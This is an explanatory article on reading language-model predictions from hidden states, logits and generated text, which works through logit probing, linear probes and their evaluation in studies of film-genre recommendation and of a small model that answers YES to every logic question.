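# Reading a language model's predictions from its logits and hidden states, compared with asking it

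## Three places to read a prediction: hidden states, logits and text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. People also use these models to predict things outside the text, such as which film a subscriber will watch next, how a group of voters will vote, or whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They usually ask the model for a prediction and take its reply at face value. Someone with enough access to the model can also read its hidden states, which are vectors it computes while producing the reply, or its logits, which are the raw scores it gives to every word it might write next.

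A model's hidden states, logits and text often give different predictions. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions, although the correct answer to half of them was NO. A simple classifier reading the model's hidden states told the two halves apart almost perfectly. To interpret such a gap, we need to know how each readout is produced from the one before it.

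### From a question to a written answer

Suppose a film service wants to know whether a user will watch a comedy next. It writes a prompt that lists the films the user has rated, asks the question, and ends with an instruction to answer YES or NO.

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. A **hidden state** is the vector for one token at one layer. By the last layer, the hidden state of the prompt's final token, h, can include information from the whole viewing history. The model uses h to predict the next token.

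The model also stores one vector for every token in its vocabulary. To score a possible next token it takes the dot product of h with that token's vector: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is the token's **logit**. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, write the whole step in one line, where g(y) is the stored vector of token y and the sum runs over the vocabulary:

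p(y) = exp(h · g(y)) / Σ exp(h · g(v))

If YES has a logit of 21, NO has 19 and all other logits are far lower, YES gets a probability of about 88% and NO about 12%. Subtracting 19 from every logit, which leaves YES at 2 and NO at 0, gives the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Finally, the program picks a token, either by taking the one with the highest logit (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. Before a random draw, the program can divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A low temperature makes the draw nearly greedy. The program then adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again for the next token, until the reply is complete.

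### What each readout takes from this process

In **direct generation**, we ask the model a question and take the text it writes as its prediction. We can also ask for a **verbalized distribution**, in which the model writes a percentage for each option ("comedy 30%, drama 25%"). The model generates these percentages as text, so they may not match the probabilities it computed for its tokens.

**Logit probing** asks the model a yes/no question about each candidate and scores the candidate by the logits of the answer tokens. *SPECTRA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) uses it to estimate what share of a user's future viewing will fall into each genre. For each genre, it averages the logits of the affirmative tokens (such as "Yes" and "yes") and subtracts the average for the negative ones. It then applies a softmax across the genres to turn the scores into shares that add up to one. An earlier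 version, PET, used the probability of "yes" as the score, which gives the same ranking of genres but flatter shares. Because these scores all lie between 0 and 1, no genre can get more than about 2.7 times the share of another when the softmax temperature is 1. The readout itself requires no training, although Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on users' histories.

With 19 genres, logit probing requires running the model on 19 prompts, while **generative classification** needs only one. The prompt is a question about which candidate the user likes most, with all the candidates as lettered options, and a single pass gives the logits of the letters. In the PET version, this prompt is nearly identical to the one for direct generation of a single favourite, but generative classification keeps the scores of all the letters, whereas direct generation keeps only the letter that the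 model writes.

"Generative classification" has a different meaning in older machine-learning work, where a generative classifier estimates how probable the input is under each label and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the label. For the film service, it would estimate how likely this viewing history is among people about to watch a comedy and compare that with how likely it is among everyone else. The lettered menu doesn't involve estimating the probability of the viewing history.

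A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that reads the hidden states. A researcher trains it on examples with known outcomes, here the hidden states for users whose next film is on record. Researchers use "probe" for both logit probing and linear probes, but only linear probes involve training and look inside the model.

| Readout | What the researcher takes | Labelled examples for the readout | Access |
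|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | The written answer | None | Text |
| Verbalized distribution | Written percentages | None | Text |
| Logit probing | YES and NO logits, one prompt per candidate | None | Token probabilities |
| Generative classification | Logits of the option letters, one prompt in all | None | Token probabilities |
| Linear probe | A hidden state | Needed | Model weights |

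### Who can get at the logits

A linear probe requires the model's weights, because the researcher has to run the model and copy vectors from its middle layers. In practice, researchers either use open-weight models, which anyone can download, or work at the company that owns the model.

Logits are easier to get than hidden states. Some companies return them through an API, the interface by which programs send requests to a model, in a slightly different form called "logprobs", short for log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that point in the text. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) points out that the resulting distribution is therefore identical. The constant changes from prompt to prompt, so the log-probability of YES from the comedy prompt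 is not directly comparable with the one from the horror prompt. Subtracting the log-probability of NO from that of YES within each prompt cancels the constant and makes the two prompts comparable.

APIs also tend to return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. OpenAI's returned only the top 20 when Costa and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models to rate moral statements from 0 to 5 while playing various characters. They gave any missing digit the lowest log-probability that the API had returned, which slightly overstates the digit's probability. The limit seldom affects yes/no questions, but with a single menu of 78 video categories, the number in one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, the API would leave out at least 58.

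Access to log-probabilities has narrowed. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. J_Kvt later reported in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that they still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models. The reply said this was intended and that log-probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models". According to xAI's *Inference API* reference, grok-4.20 and newer models do not support the list of top log-probabilities, and the system silently ignores requests for it. Anthropic's interface for OpenAI-style requests to Claude also ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns the field empty, according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation.

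According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can get log-probabilities only when they set reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without working through the problem first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers cannot get log-probabilities from those two. Anyone who wants to try logit probing on a model near the frontier will mostly have to use an open-weight one.

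Someone who can see only a model's text can estimate its answer probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Costa and colleagues tested this on the smallest GPT models in their set, with 50 repetitions per question at three temperatures, and the counts agreed well with the curves they had computed from log-probabilities. However, counting takes more requests. Their main benchmark, with 30 questions, 100 characters and 10 repetitions, took 30,000 requests per model, whereas log-probabilities would have needed 3,000.

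Counting also fails when the model is nearly certain. If YES leads NO by 8 logits, NO turns up about once in 3,000 draws at temperature 1; if it leads by 6, about once in 400. After a hundred draws the two cases will usually look the same, though a single reading of the logits distinguishes them. If the model reasons before it answers, the count measures how often the whole process ends in yes rather than the probability of YES as the first token.

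### The logit margin and the linear probe

The **logit margin** is the logit of one answer token minus the logit of the other, here YES minus NO. Since each logit is a dot product with the same hidden state, the subtraction collapses into a single dot product:

m = h · g(YES) − h · g(NO) = u · h, where u = g(YES) − g(NO)

The margin is also the natural logarithm of the odds, p(YES) divided by p(NO), because the bottom line of the softmax cancels.

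Training fixes the direction u, so the model uses the same u for questions about comedies, horror films and logic puzzles, as long as the answer words stay the same. The model's evidence about a user's taste affects the answer only to the extent that it moves h along u.

A linear probe has the same form, s = w · h + b, but the researcher fits the direction w and the constant b to labelled examples, and can use hidden states from an earlier layer or a different token. A linear probe can therefore detect information that the margin misses. For example, if hidden states had only two entries and u were (1, 0), users with hidden states (2, 1) and (2, −1) would both have a margin of 2. If the second entry tracked who goes on to watch a comedy, a linear probe with w = (0, 1) would separate the two users.

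In a real model, part of the hidden state can be irrelevant to the entire output, not only to the choice between one pair of answer words. Marconato and colleagues prove that only part of the hidden state affects the differences between logits. Any component at right angles to that part has no effect on the next-token probabilities, so two models can produce identical probabilities from different hidden states. A linear probe can still read such a component.

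### What gets lost on the way to a one-word answer

Suppose the program allows only YES or NO and takes the one with the higher logit. The answer is then YES when the margin m is above zero and NO when it is below. The hidden state determines the margin, and the margin determines the answer, but the margin can't be recovered from the answer, or the hidden state from the margin. So the best possible prediction from the answer cannot be better than the best possible prediction from the margin, which in turn cannot be better than the best possible prediction from the hidden state. Villuri and colleagues state this as a formal proposition, using a result on comparing experiments that David Blackwell published in 1953.

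Three users show what the last step throws away.

| User | Logit margin | Probability of YES | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | 95% | yes |
| Ben | +2 | 88% | yes |
| Chloe | +1 | 73% | yes |

A service with one free ticket to a comedy could not choose a recipient from the answers, but the margins rank Ana first. The margins average 2, with a standard deviation of 1, so this group has a **threshold offset** of 2, meaning that its average margin lies two standard deviations from the point where the answer flips. If the offset is large enough, a model gives everyone the same answer, however well its margins rank them.

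Written lists lose information in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues note that if a model lists a user's top three genres, a distribution built from that list alone can't include a fourth.

The proposition concerns the best possible use of each readout, and a real linear probe may fall well short of that. With forty labelled users and a hidden state of a thousand entries, the fitted direction could easily be worse than u, which needs no labels. The proposition also applies only to the last layer's hidden state at the token where the model produces its answer. A linear probe on one token at a middle layer lacks any information the model later brings in from other tokens, so it isn't guaranteed to do better than the margin, and whether it does has to be measured.

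The limit also stops applying when the model writes out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes input, and the model runs again with access to the hidden states of all earlier tokens. It might list the comedies in the viewing history one by one and count them. When it then writes YES or NO, the answer depends on a new hidden state that did not exist when the prompt ended. The chain still holds from that hidden state onward, but the margin from before the reasoning no longer limits the answer. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, the small model that always said YES would have reached 81.0% accuracy with a well-chosen cut-off on its margins. When they let it write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, it reached 90.2%. They don't settle how the reasoning raised accuracy, but extra computation is a natural guess, since moving the cut-off could not have produced that gain.

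### Scoring a ranking with AUC

Accuracy is poorly suited to comparing a score with a one-word answer because it depends on the cut-off chosen for the score. Most comparisons of readouts therefore use **AUC**, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose Ana and Ben go on to watch a comedy and Chloe does not. The margins correctly order both pairs of a watcher and a non-watcher (Ana with Chloe and Ben with Chloe), so their AUC is 1. If instead Ana and Chloe watch one and Ben does not, the margins order one pair correctly and the other incorrectly, so their AUC is 0.5. The written answers have an AUC of 0.5 in both cases, because all three are the same and a tie counts as half.

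Adding 10 to every margin would not change the AUC. The AUC can therefore be used to test whether a readout contains information, but not whether 88% of users given an 88% chance of YES will watch a comedy. For a plain yes/no answer, the AUC is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. Reducing a graded score to two values usually lowers the AUC, even with an ideal cut-off, so part of the gap between logits and text comes from this reduction and would appear in any model.

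### Why a linear probe needs controls

When a linear probe correctly predicts something that the model's answers get wrong, researchers often speak of **hidden knowledge**, meaning information that they can read from a model's internals but not from its answers. However, a probe can easily score well by accident. A classifier with a thousand adjustable weights can fit almost any labels on a few hundred examples, including meaningless ones. Villuri and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work on probe design to support the general point that interpreting a linear probe's accuracy requires controls to separate what the hidden states contain from what the classifier learns by itself.

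A linear probe needs to be tested on new examples, but splitting the examples at random may not be enough. Two prompts about the same user share most of their viewing history, so a probe trained on one can score well on the other by matching that history. Holding out whole groups avoids this. Villuri and colleagues had 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. They trained on 29 structures, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. They chose which layer to read using only the training structures, because trying every layer and reporting the best test score would also inflate the result. For the film service, the equivalent is to test only on users who don't appear in the training data.

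Another check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the linear probe. If it still scores well above 0.5 on held-out cases with shuffled labels, the set-up probably has a leak.

The control that most weakens probing results in practice is the text-only baseline, which measures how well one could predict without the model's internals. A user who has watched forty comedies will probably watch another, and a linear probe that only finds the number of comedies in the hidden state has found something anyone could count in the prompt. Villuri and colleagues encountered this problem when they had models write conclusions and tried to predict from hidden states which ones were correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, linear probes reached an AUC of 0.818 under the strict definition of a correct answer, while ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete,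 reached 0.947. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be identified from the text alone. Villuri and colleagues recommend the logit margin as a further baseline, because a linear probe that only matches it has found nothing that the token probabilities did not already show.

The choice of labels also affects what a linear probe measures. A probe trained on what users actually watched measures something different from a **revealed belief**, which is what a model assumes about a user, inferred from how it answers later requests.

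Even if a linear probe passes all of these checks, it shows only that the information can be decoded, and the model may not use it. Villuri and colleagues make this point, citing a 2022 review of probing by Yonatan Belinkov. In the two-entry example above, the second entry separates the users perfectly but has no influence on the answer. To find out whether a model uses what a linear probe reads, a researcher has to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes. Villuri and colleagues did not do this, and they describe their linear probes as correlational.

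## Predicting what people will watch and where they will eat

The film service in the previous section was a simplified version of an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They compared logit probing, generative classification and direct generation on the same fine-tuned models, first as Preference Evolution Tracking (PET) and then, in a revised version, as SPECTRA. Because the model stays the same, any difference in the predictions must come from the readout or its prompt. Logit probing ranked users' top ten film genres much better than the models did in their written lists. For one of the two models, though, written answers were just as good at naming a single favourite genre.

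Zhang and colleagues used two open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They first continued each model's pre-training on text from the domain, so that it learned general patterns of taste. They then fine-tuned it on pairs that matched a user's history up to some date with the mix of categories in that user's later activity. This trained both models to predict later behaviour before the comparison began.

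### The algorithms on three genres

PET's sample prompt describes a user who gave *Inception* and *The Godfather* five stars and *Toy Story* four. Suppose the only genres are drama, comedy and horror. Logit probing needs three prompts, each with the user's whole history and a question about one genre. For each prompt, the program reads the logits of three affirmative tokens (Yes, Y, y) and three negative ones (No, N, n). SPECTRA applies the softmax to the logit margins, and PET applies it to the probabilities of yes. With invented margins of 2, 1 and −1, the genres' shares are as follows.

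| Genre | Logit margin | Share from margins (SPECTRA) | Probability of yes | Share from probabilities (PET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 2 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 41.6% |
| Comedy | 1 | 25.9% | 0.73 | 35.8% |
| Horror | −1 | 3.5% | 0.27 | 22.6% |

Each score estimates whether the user likes a genre, not how much of it they will watch. Someone can like both drama and comedy, and the model could give each a yes probability of 0.99. Using a softmax to turn these scores into viewing shares is a convention, and only a comparison with real viewing can show whether the shares are accurate.

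In generative classification, a single prompt lists drama, comedy and horror as options A, B and C. If the letters get logits of 20, 16 and 12, the softmax gives them shares of 98%, 2% and 0.03%. These shares measure how sure the model is that drama is the user's favourite, so a confident model would give drama nearly 100% even for a user who watches almost as much comedy.

For direct generation, Zhang and colleagues asked the model to write the letters of the top genres in order and took its answer as the prediction. They used a separate prompt for each list length, so the top-five list can differ from the first half of the top-ten list.

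Some companies now sell models that directly return a score for every option. *JevVibe* (2026) describes one from TypeSafe AI called Jev. A developer submits a fixed set of candidates, and Jev evaluates them in parallel within one query and returns a probability for each. This is the same kind of output that generative classification produces, but the developer doesn't have to handle logits.

### The cost of many categories

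Logit probing takes longer as the number of categories grows. On one A100 graphics processor, Zhang and colleagues measured about 0.10 seconds for a written list of five genres and 0.10 seconds per category for logit probing. The prompts for one user all begin with the same history, so storing and reusing the model's computations for that part cuts the time to about 0.05 seconds per category. At that rate, probing takes roughly one second for 19 film genres but over a minute for the 1,311 business categories on the review site Yelp. Users don't have to wait for this if the service can update its predictions once a day and store them.

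Generative classification still needs only one pass, but the alphabet has too few letters to label 1,311 options. According to Zhang and colleagues, its logits also tend to be unstable when the model must spread probability over many arbitrary labels.

PET handles Yelp's 1,311 categories in two stages, using 26 groups that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 sorted them into, such as "Food & Restaurants" and "Health & Medical". The fine-tuned model first scores the groups by logit probing. It then scores the sub-categories inside selected groups, with a prompt that assumes the user is interested in the group. A sub-category's score is the product of the two results, so if food gets 60% and Mexican restaurants get 30% within food, Mexican restaurants get 18%. PET then applies another softmax to these products, which keeps their order but makes the shares more even.

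In PET's main demonstration, the program looked inside only the top group. For food, which has 19 sub-categories, this takes 45 prompts instead of 1,311. The reduction depends on skipping the other groups, which an operator looking for niche interests has a reason not to do. SPECTRA's settings for Yelp expand all 26 groups.

### How to score a ranking and a distribution

Zhang and colleagues score rankings with **NDCG**, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. It rewards a ranking for putting the genres a user watches most near the top. If s(r) is the true share of the genre at rank r, then:

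DCG@k = s(1)/log₂(2) + s(2)/log₂(3) + … + s(k)/log₂(k + 1)

NDCG@k divides DCG@k by the DCG@k of the best possible ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose our user goes on to watch 60% drama, 30% comedy and 10% horror. The correct order has a DCG@3 of 0.839. Swapping drama and comedy lowers it to 0.729, which gives an NDCG of 0.87. Reversing the correct order gives an NDCG of 0.70, the lowest possible for this user, so NDCG values can look high even for bad rankings.

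To compare whole distributions, they use **Jensen-Shannon divergence**. We take the true shares P and the predicted shares Q, average them to get M, and measure how far each lies from that average:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap at all. In our example, all three sets of shares are in the right order, so each has an NDCG of 1. But their divergences from the true viewing shares are 0.016 for the shares from margins, 0.032 for those from yes probabilities and 0.19 for those from letters.

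A written list has no shares, so we have to assign them before we can compute a divergence. SPECTRA gives each of five listed genres 20% and all others nothing. Equal shares make even a correct list score poorly. If our model correctly wrote "drama, comedy" and we gave each genre half, the divergence would be 0.07, more than twice that of the PET shares. The ranking scores are therefore a fairer way to compare writing with logits.

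### Results for film genres

Zhang and colleagues used 33 million ratings by 200,000 users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, covering 19 genres. They trained on the first 80% of each user's sessions and tested on the rest. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B when predicting all of a user's held-out viewing from eight sessions of history. It also includes Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a model built for ranking, which they used without further training.

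| Method | NDCG@1 | NDCG@5 | NDCG@10 | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 0.848 | 0.530 | 0.613 | about 0.5 |
| Logit probing | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.863 | 0.316 |
| Generative classification | 0.846 | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.801 | 0.701 | 0.721 | 0.406 |

Logit probing beat the written lists by 55% at five genres and by 41% at ten, but the written answers were slightly better for the single favourite. In predicting only the next session, logit probing scored 0.780 at ten genres, against 0.529 for the written lists.

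About 87% of the genres in the written five-item lists turned up in the user's later viewing, compared with 96% for logit probing. Including minor interests and leaving out major ones seems to have been a bigger problem for the written lists than including genres the user never watched.

Generative classification has the worst divergence in the table, although its ranking is respectable. A likely reason is that the model is asked which genre is the favourite, so the letters' probabilities can be far more lopsided than anyone's actual viewing, as in the three-genre example.

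With the DeepSeek model, logit probing scored highest at every length, with an NDCG@10 of 0.872 against 0.546 for direct generation. Generative classification did no better than direct generation at ten genres (0.542) and much worse at one (0.362 against 0.605). The last result is odd because the prompts for writing one letter and for generative classification are nearly identical, so the letter with the highest logit should usually be the letter the model writes, as it evidently was for Qwen. The small difference in wording may have changed the answer, or the DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, may often have begun its reply with something other than a letter. Reading logits doesn't help if they are for a token that doesn't carry the answer.

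### Why written lists get worse as they get longer

PET offers three explanations, all from earlier research on text generation.

One problem, called exposure bias, is that errors build up as a model writes a list. During training, the model learns to continue correct lists, but when it writes its own, it has to continue whatever it has already written. If it starts with horror for someone who never watches horror, it has to choose the second genre after an opening unlike those in its training, and another poor choice makes the third genre even harder to predict.

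Models also tend to favour tokens that are common in their training text. If the letter A gets an extra logit or two regardless of which genre it labels, that genre ranks higher. This should also affect generative classification, because it reads the logits of the same letters. Logit probing is less affected because it uses the same answer words for every genre. A general bias towards yes raises all the margins by a similar amount and does not change their order.

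The last explanation is that greedy decoding can miss the most probable list, because it fixes each token before computing probabilities for the next. Suppose the model gives drama a probability of 0.5 as the first genre and comedy 0.4. After drama, it gives no genre more than 0.2, but after comedy, it gives drama 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with drama and produces a two-genre list with a probability of at most 0.10, while "comedy, drama" has a probability of 0.36. Beam search, which keeps several partial lists at once, makes such mistakes rarer without ruling them out.

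All three would hurt a list of five more than a single letter, which fits Qwen's results. But the experiments don't separate them, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, could be another cause. *Spectrum Tuning* shows in three model families that current post-training can make a model's output cover fewer of the valid answers and match a target distribution less well. Such a model might keep listing mainstream genres. No one has tested whether post-training had this effect on the film lists.

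Some information gets lost even when the model writes only one judgement. When language models grade the quality of texts, researchers usually take the grade the model writes. Wang, Zhang and Choi, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging all possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, consistently beat taking the most probable one, whether the model judged texts singly, in pairs or in lists. The benefit of reading token probabilities therefore seems unlikely to be limited to films.

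### How much the readout explains

The size of the gap on MovieLens is less certain than PET's main table suggests. With five sessions of history, the table gives an NDCG@10 of 0.629 for direct generation and 0.825 for logit probing, a 31% advantage for logit probing. In a check on the wording of the prompt, Zhang and colleagues report 0.76 and 0.86 for what appears to be the same setting, a 13% advantage. With three sessions, the same check puts the advantage at only 9%. Logit probing scores higher in every comparison, but the size of its advantage probably depends on details of how the researchers asked for the lists and scored them. Logit probing's own scores were steadier, changing by at most 0.02 when the researchers reworded its prompt once or reduced the answer words to a plain Yes and No.

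Fine-tuning may also have favoured logit probing. SPECTRA takes its sets of yes and no tokens from the original fine-tuning recipe, which suggests that the models were fine-tuned to give yes/no answers. If so, logit probing used the format they were trained on, while direct generation required one they were trained on less or not at all. Fine-tuning a model to write ranked lists might narrow the gap.

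The gap can't show that the model has hidden knowledge of users' tastes, because both readouts come from models already trained on what users did next. SPECTRA also tests Qwen3-8B before this training, but only with logit probing. On long-term viewing, the model reached an NDCG@10 of 0.889 before training and 0.863 after full training. Training raised the next-session score from 0.727 to 0.780. The ability to rank genres from a user's history was therefore largely there before this training. To find out whether the model failed to express that ability, one would need to compare these rankings with the lists the same model writes before training.

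A high score before training may also mean that the task is easy. The prompt lists each film with its genres, so counting them is the obvious text-only baseline. Zhang and colleagues discuss such counts and concede that they can be strong on MovieLens, where tastes are fairly stable, but give no scores for them. They argue that counting measures how well past viewing predicts future viewing, whereas they want to know whether a model's logits contain a usable distribution of preferences. That is a fair defence of comparing only the readouts, but a film service would need the baseline scores to decide whether it needs a language model at all.

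The test data came from the same users as the training data, but from a later date. This affects all the readouts of the fine-tuned models alike, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between the readouts, but scores may be lower for people who weren't in the training data.

### Restaurants and other businesses on Yelp

The largest gap in the study is on Yelp's 26 top groups, where direct generation had an NDCG@1 of 0.008 and logit probing had 0.980. NDCG@1 is the true share of the chosen group divided by the share of the user's biggest group. Zhang and colleagues explain that the written top choice rarely contains the true category, but that can't fully explain a score worse than guessing. A random choice among 26 groups has an average share of 1/26, so it would score at least 0.038 on average.

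The model did five times worse than chance at naming someone's main interest on Yelp, even though it had trained on Yelp histories and did very well on films. A formatting failure is more likely than an inability to predict. The model may have written a category's name when the program expected a letter, or used letters that didn't match the listed options. Checking the written replies would settle this, but until someone does, the Yelp result is poor evidence about what gets lost between logits and text.

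The high score for logit probing is also less impressive than it looks, because Food & Restaurants accounts for about 64% of all activity. A rule that predicted this category for everyone would probably score well too.

The results for the food group are more mixed. For Qwen, direct generation beat generative classification at both NDCG@5 and NDCG@10, which contradicts PET's description of the results. For the DeepSeek model, generative classification did better. As with the DeepSeek model on films, reading the letters' logits was not reliably better than letting the model write its answer.

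### A good order with poor shares

Zhang and colleagues say their method recovers a user's whole distribution of interests, including rare ones. The ranking results support part of that claim, but the predicted shares are quite inaccurate. On MovieLens, logit probing underestimated drama's share by 7.9 percentage points, action's by 5.9 and comedy's by 4.0. It gave the least popular genres 23.9% in total, compared with 22.2% in the written lists and a true figure of 9.7%. SPECTRA counts the extra weight on rare genres as an improvement over the lists, but it made the estimate of their total share less accurate.

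Yelp has a more extreme example. Food & Restaurants had a true share of 63.9%, and logit probing predicted 8.7%.

PET's scoring rule can explain such errors because it limits how far apart two shares can be. Even if one of 26 groups had a yes probability of 1 and the rest had 0, its share would be only 9.8%. With 19 genres, the limit is 13.1%. SPECTRA, the revised version, describes a rule without this limit. Yet it reports the same divergence as PET, 0.316, and its 8.7% for food is just below PET's 9.8% limit, which suggests that the published results still come from the old rule. If so, much of the error arose after the logits were computed, and better shares could be calculated from the same logits without running the model again.

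The untrained Qwen model gave every genre nearly the same average share, with differences of at most 3 percentage points, and its divergence was 0.338. Training reduced the divergence only slightly, to 0.316.

Flat shares also affect the fairness finding. Zhang and colleagues divided users into four groups by how much of their later viewing was in unpopular genres. Compared with the equal-share lists, logit probing reduced the divergence in every group, and on MovieLens the reduction was 1.28 times as large for users with the most unusual tastes as for those with the most mainstream. A method that spreads its predictions thinly across genres would tend to suit people with unusual tastes, whether or not its predictions reflected anything specific to them.

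Both versions also offer mathematical arguments for logit probing. According to PET's lemma, sorting by PET's scores gives the best possible NDCG. But the lemma assumes that the scores already match the order of the user's true preferences on average, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. The lemma doesn't establish whether a real model's logits have this property, which the experiment is supposed to test.

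SPECTRA replaces the lemma with theorems whose conditions can be checked. According to one, logit probing finds exactly the right top k genres if no share is off by more than ε and the true gap between the kth genre and the next is larger than 2ε. It then beats any written list with a different top k. For a user whose drama share is off by the average 7.9 points, the fifth genre would have to lead the sixth by almost 16 points. A fifth genre can't have more than 20% of a user's viewing, so very few people could meet that condition.

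Another theorem gives a condition under which the shares from logit probing are guaranteed to be closer to the truth than any distribution based on the written list. Closeness is measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For a list, this distance is at least the share of viewing that falls outside it. The guarantee holds if that missing share is larger than the square root of the product of 2 ln(2) and the divergence of logit probing. With a divergence of 0.316, the list would have to miss more than 66% of what the user goes on to watch, which is a lot for five genres out of 19. Logit probing can still do better when the condition isn't met, and the measurements on MovieLens show that it did there, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

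### Short videos

The last test used 50 million records from 16,000 users of a large short-video platform, covering 78 categories of video. The target was each category's share of viewing time over the following 14 days. Zhang and colleagues compared logit probing with the model the platform uses to rank videos. On rare categories, logit probing had an NDCG@20 of 0.197, compared with 0.024 for the platform's model.

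The eightfold lead comes from a narrow comparison. It covers only rare categories, while the platform's model is built to rank individual videos and does best on popular ones. Zhang and colleagues say it isn't a head-to-head test of the two systems. They also analysed only highly active users, with at least 21 active days in the past month, whose histories contain far more information than most people's. And because the comparison is with a different model, not a different readout of the same one, it doesn't show whether the language model's written lists would have done worse.

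A language model's genre shares may be most useful as an extra input to an ordinary recommender. On MovieLens, Zhang and colleagues added them to the scores of SASRec, a standard model that predicts the next film from the sequence of earlier ones. The overall gain was tiny, but for films of medium popularity, about which SASRec had less data, NDCG@10 rose by 40%, from 0.0356 to 0.0497.

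## A model that answers yes to every question

Zhang and colleagues trained their film models on what users watched next, so their comparison couldn't show whether a model holds knowledge it fails to express. Villuri and colleagues looked for such knowledge in models they had not trained, using logic problems with a definite right answer. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to every question. Its logits still tended to rank true conclusions above false ones, and moving the cut-off between YES and NO raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

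### True and false conclusions

The problems come from *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025). GPT-5 wrote 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps in logical notation, then rewrote each one for 20 topics. In a weather example, the rules are that moisture over a city produces thunderclouds, thunderclouds bring heavy rain, and the temperature drops wherever a cold front passes. Moisture is converging over the city and a cold front is passing the airport. It follows that heavy rain falls and that the temperature drops at the airport.

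This gave Villuri and colleagues 600 true conclusions. For each one, a language model made a false version by changing one element of its meaning, such as "temperatures drop" to "temperatures rise". The researchers gave it rules for these edits and had the results checked independently. They then gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises with one conclusion at a time and asked whether the conclusion was valid.

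A language model might leave traces in the sentences it edits, so the researchers also produced 503 false conclusions by fixed rules. The rules negated the sentence, strengthened a quantifier (for example, "some" to "all"), or swapped the roles of two things in it. In 73 cases, the false conclusion used the same words as the true one in a different order, with small grammatical changes in three of them.

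Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,703 conclusions. Reversing the answer options made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, so that YES became the right answer for false conclusions, accuracy fell to 38%, although a constant YES would still have scored 50%. The model wrote NO 40 times, and 32 of these were for false conclusions, where NO was the right answer to the original question.

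Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found the same tendency to answer yes on different questions. They tested 29 models on inferences with words like "probably" and "might", turning off written reasoning where they could. On questions without a negation, Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97.0% of the invalid ones. They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where yes is right and one for questions where no is right. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5, and the best scored 0.675.

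### What the hidden states contain

A linear probe on Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states separated true from false conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8% on logical structures that were not in its training data. The AUC was at least 0.90 on each of the 30 structures.

The early layers contain little of this information. The probe's AUC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and reached about 0.95 by layer 16. A probe that relied only on word choice should do well much earlier, so the model probably computes the result in its middle layers. Text-only baselines also did worse. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave an AUC of 0.759, and a separate text encoder gave 0.642.

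However, a probe could also succeed by detecting implausible conclusions, without comparing them with the premises. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt to test this, the probe's AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so a probe can still do fairly well from the conclusion alone. For negated conclusions, the AUC was 0.933 even without the premises.

Role swaps are a better test, because the false sentence is grammatical and uses the same words as the true one. The AUC on role swaps was 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them, which is the strongest evidence that the model compares conclusions with premises. The headline figure of 0.964 reflects both that comparison and how plausible the conclusions are on their own.

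### From the hidden state to the answer

Villuri and colleagues ran the same test on two larger models from the same family. In the forced-choice version, the model could only answer YES or NO.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
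| AUC of the linear probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
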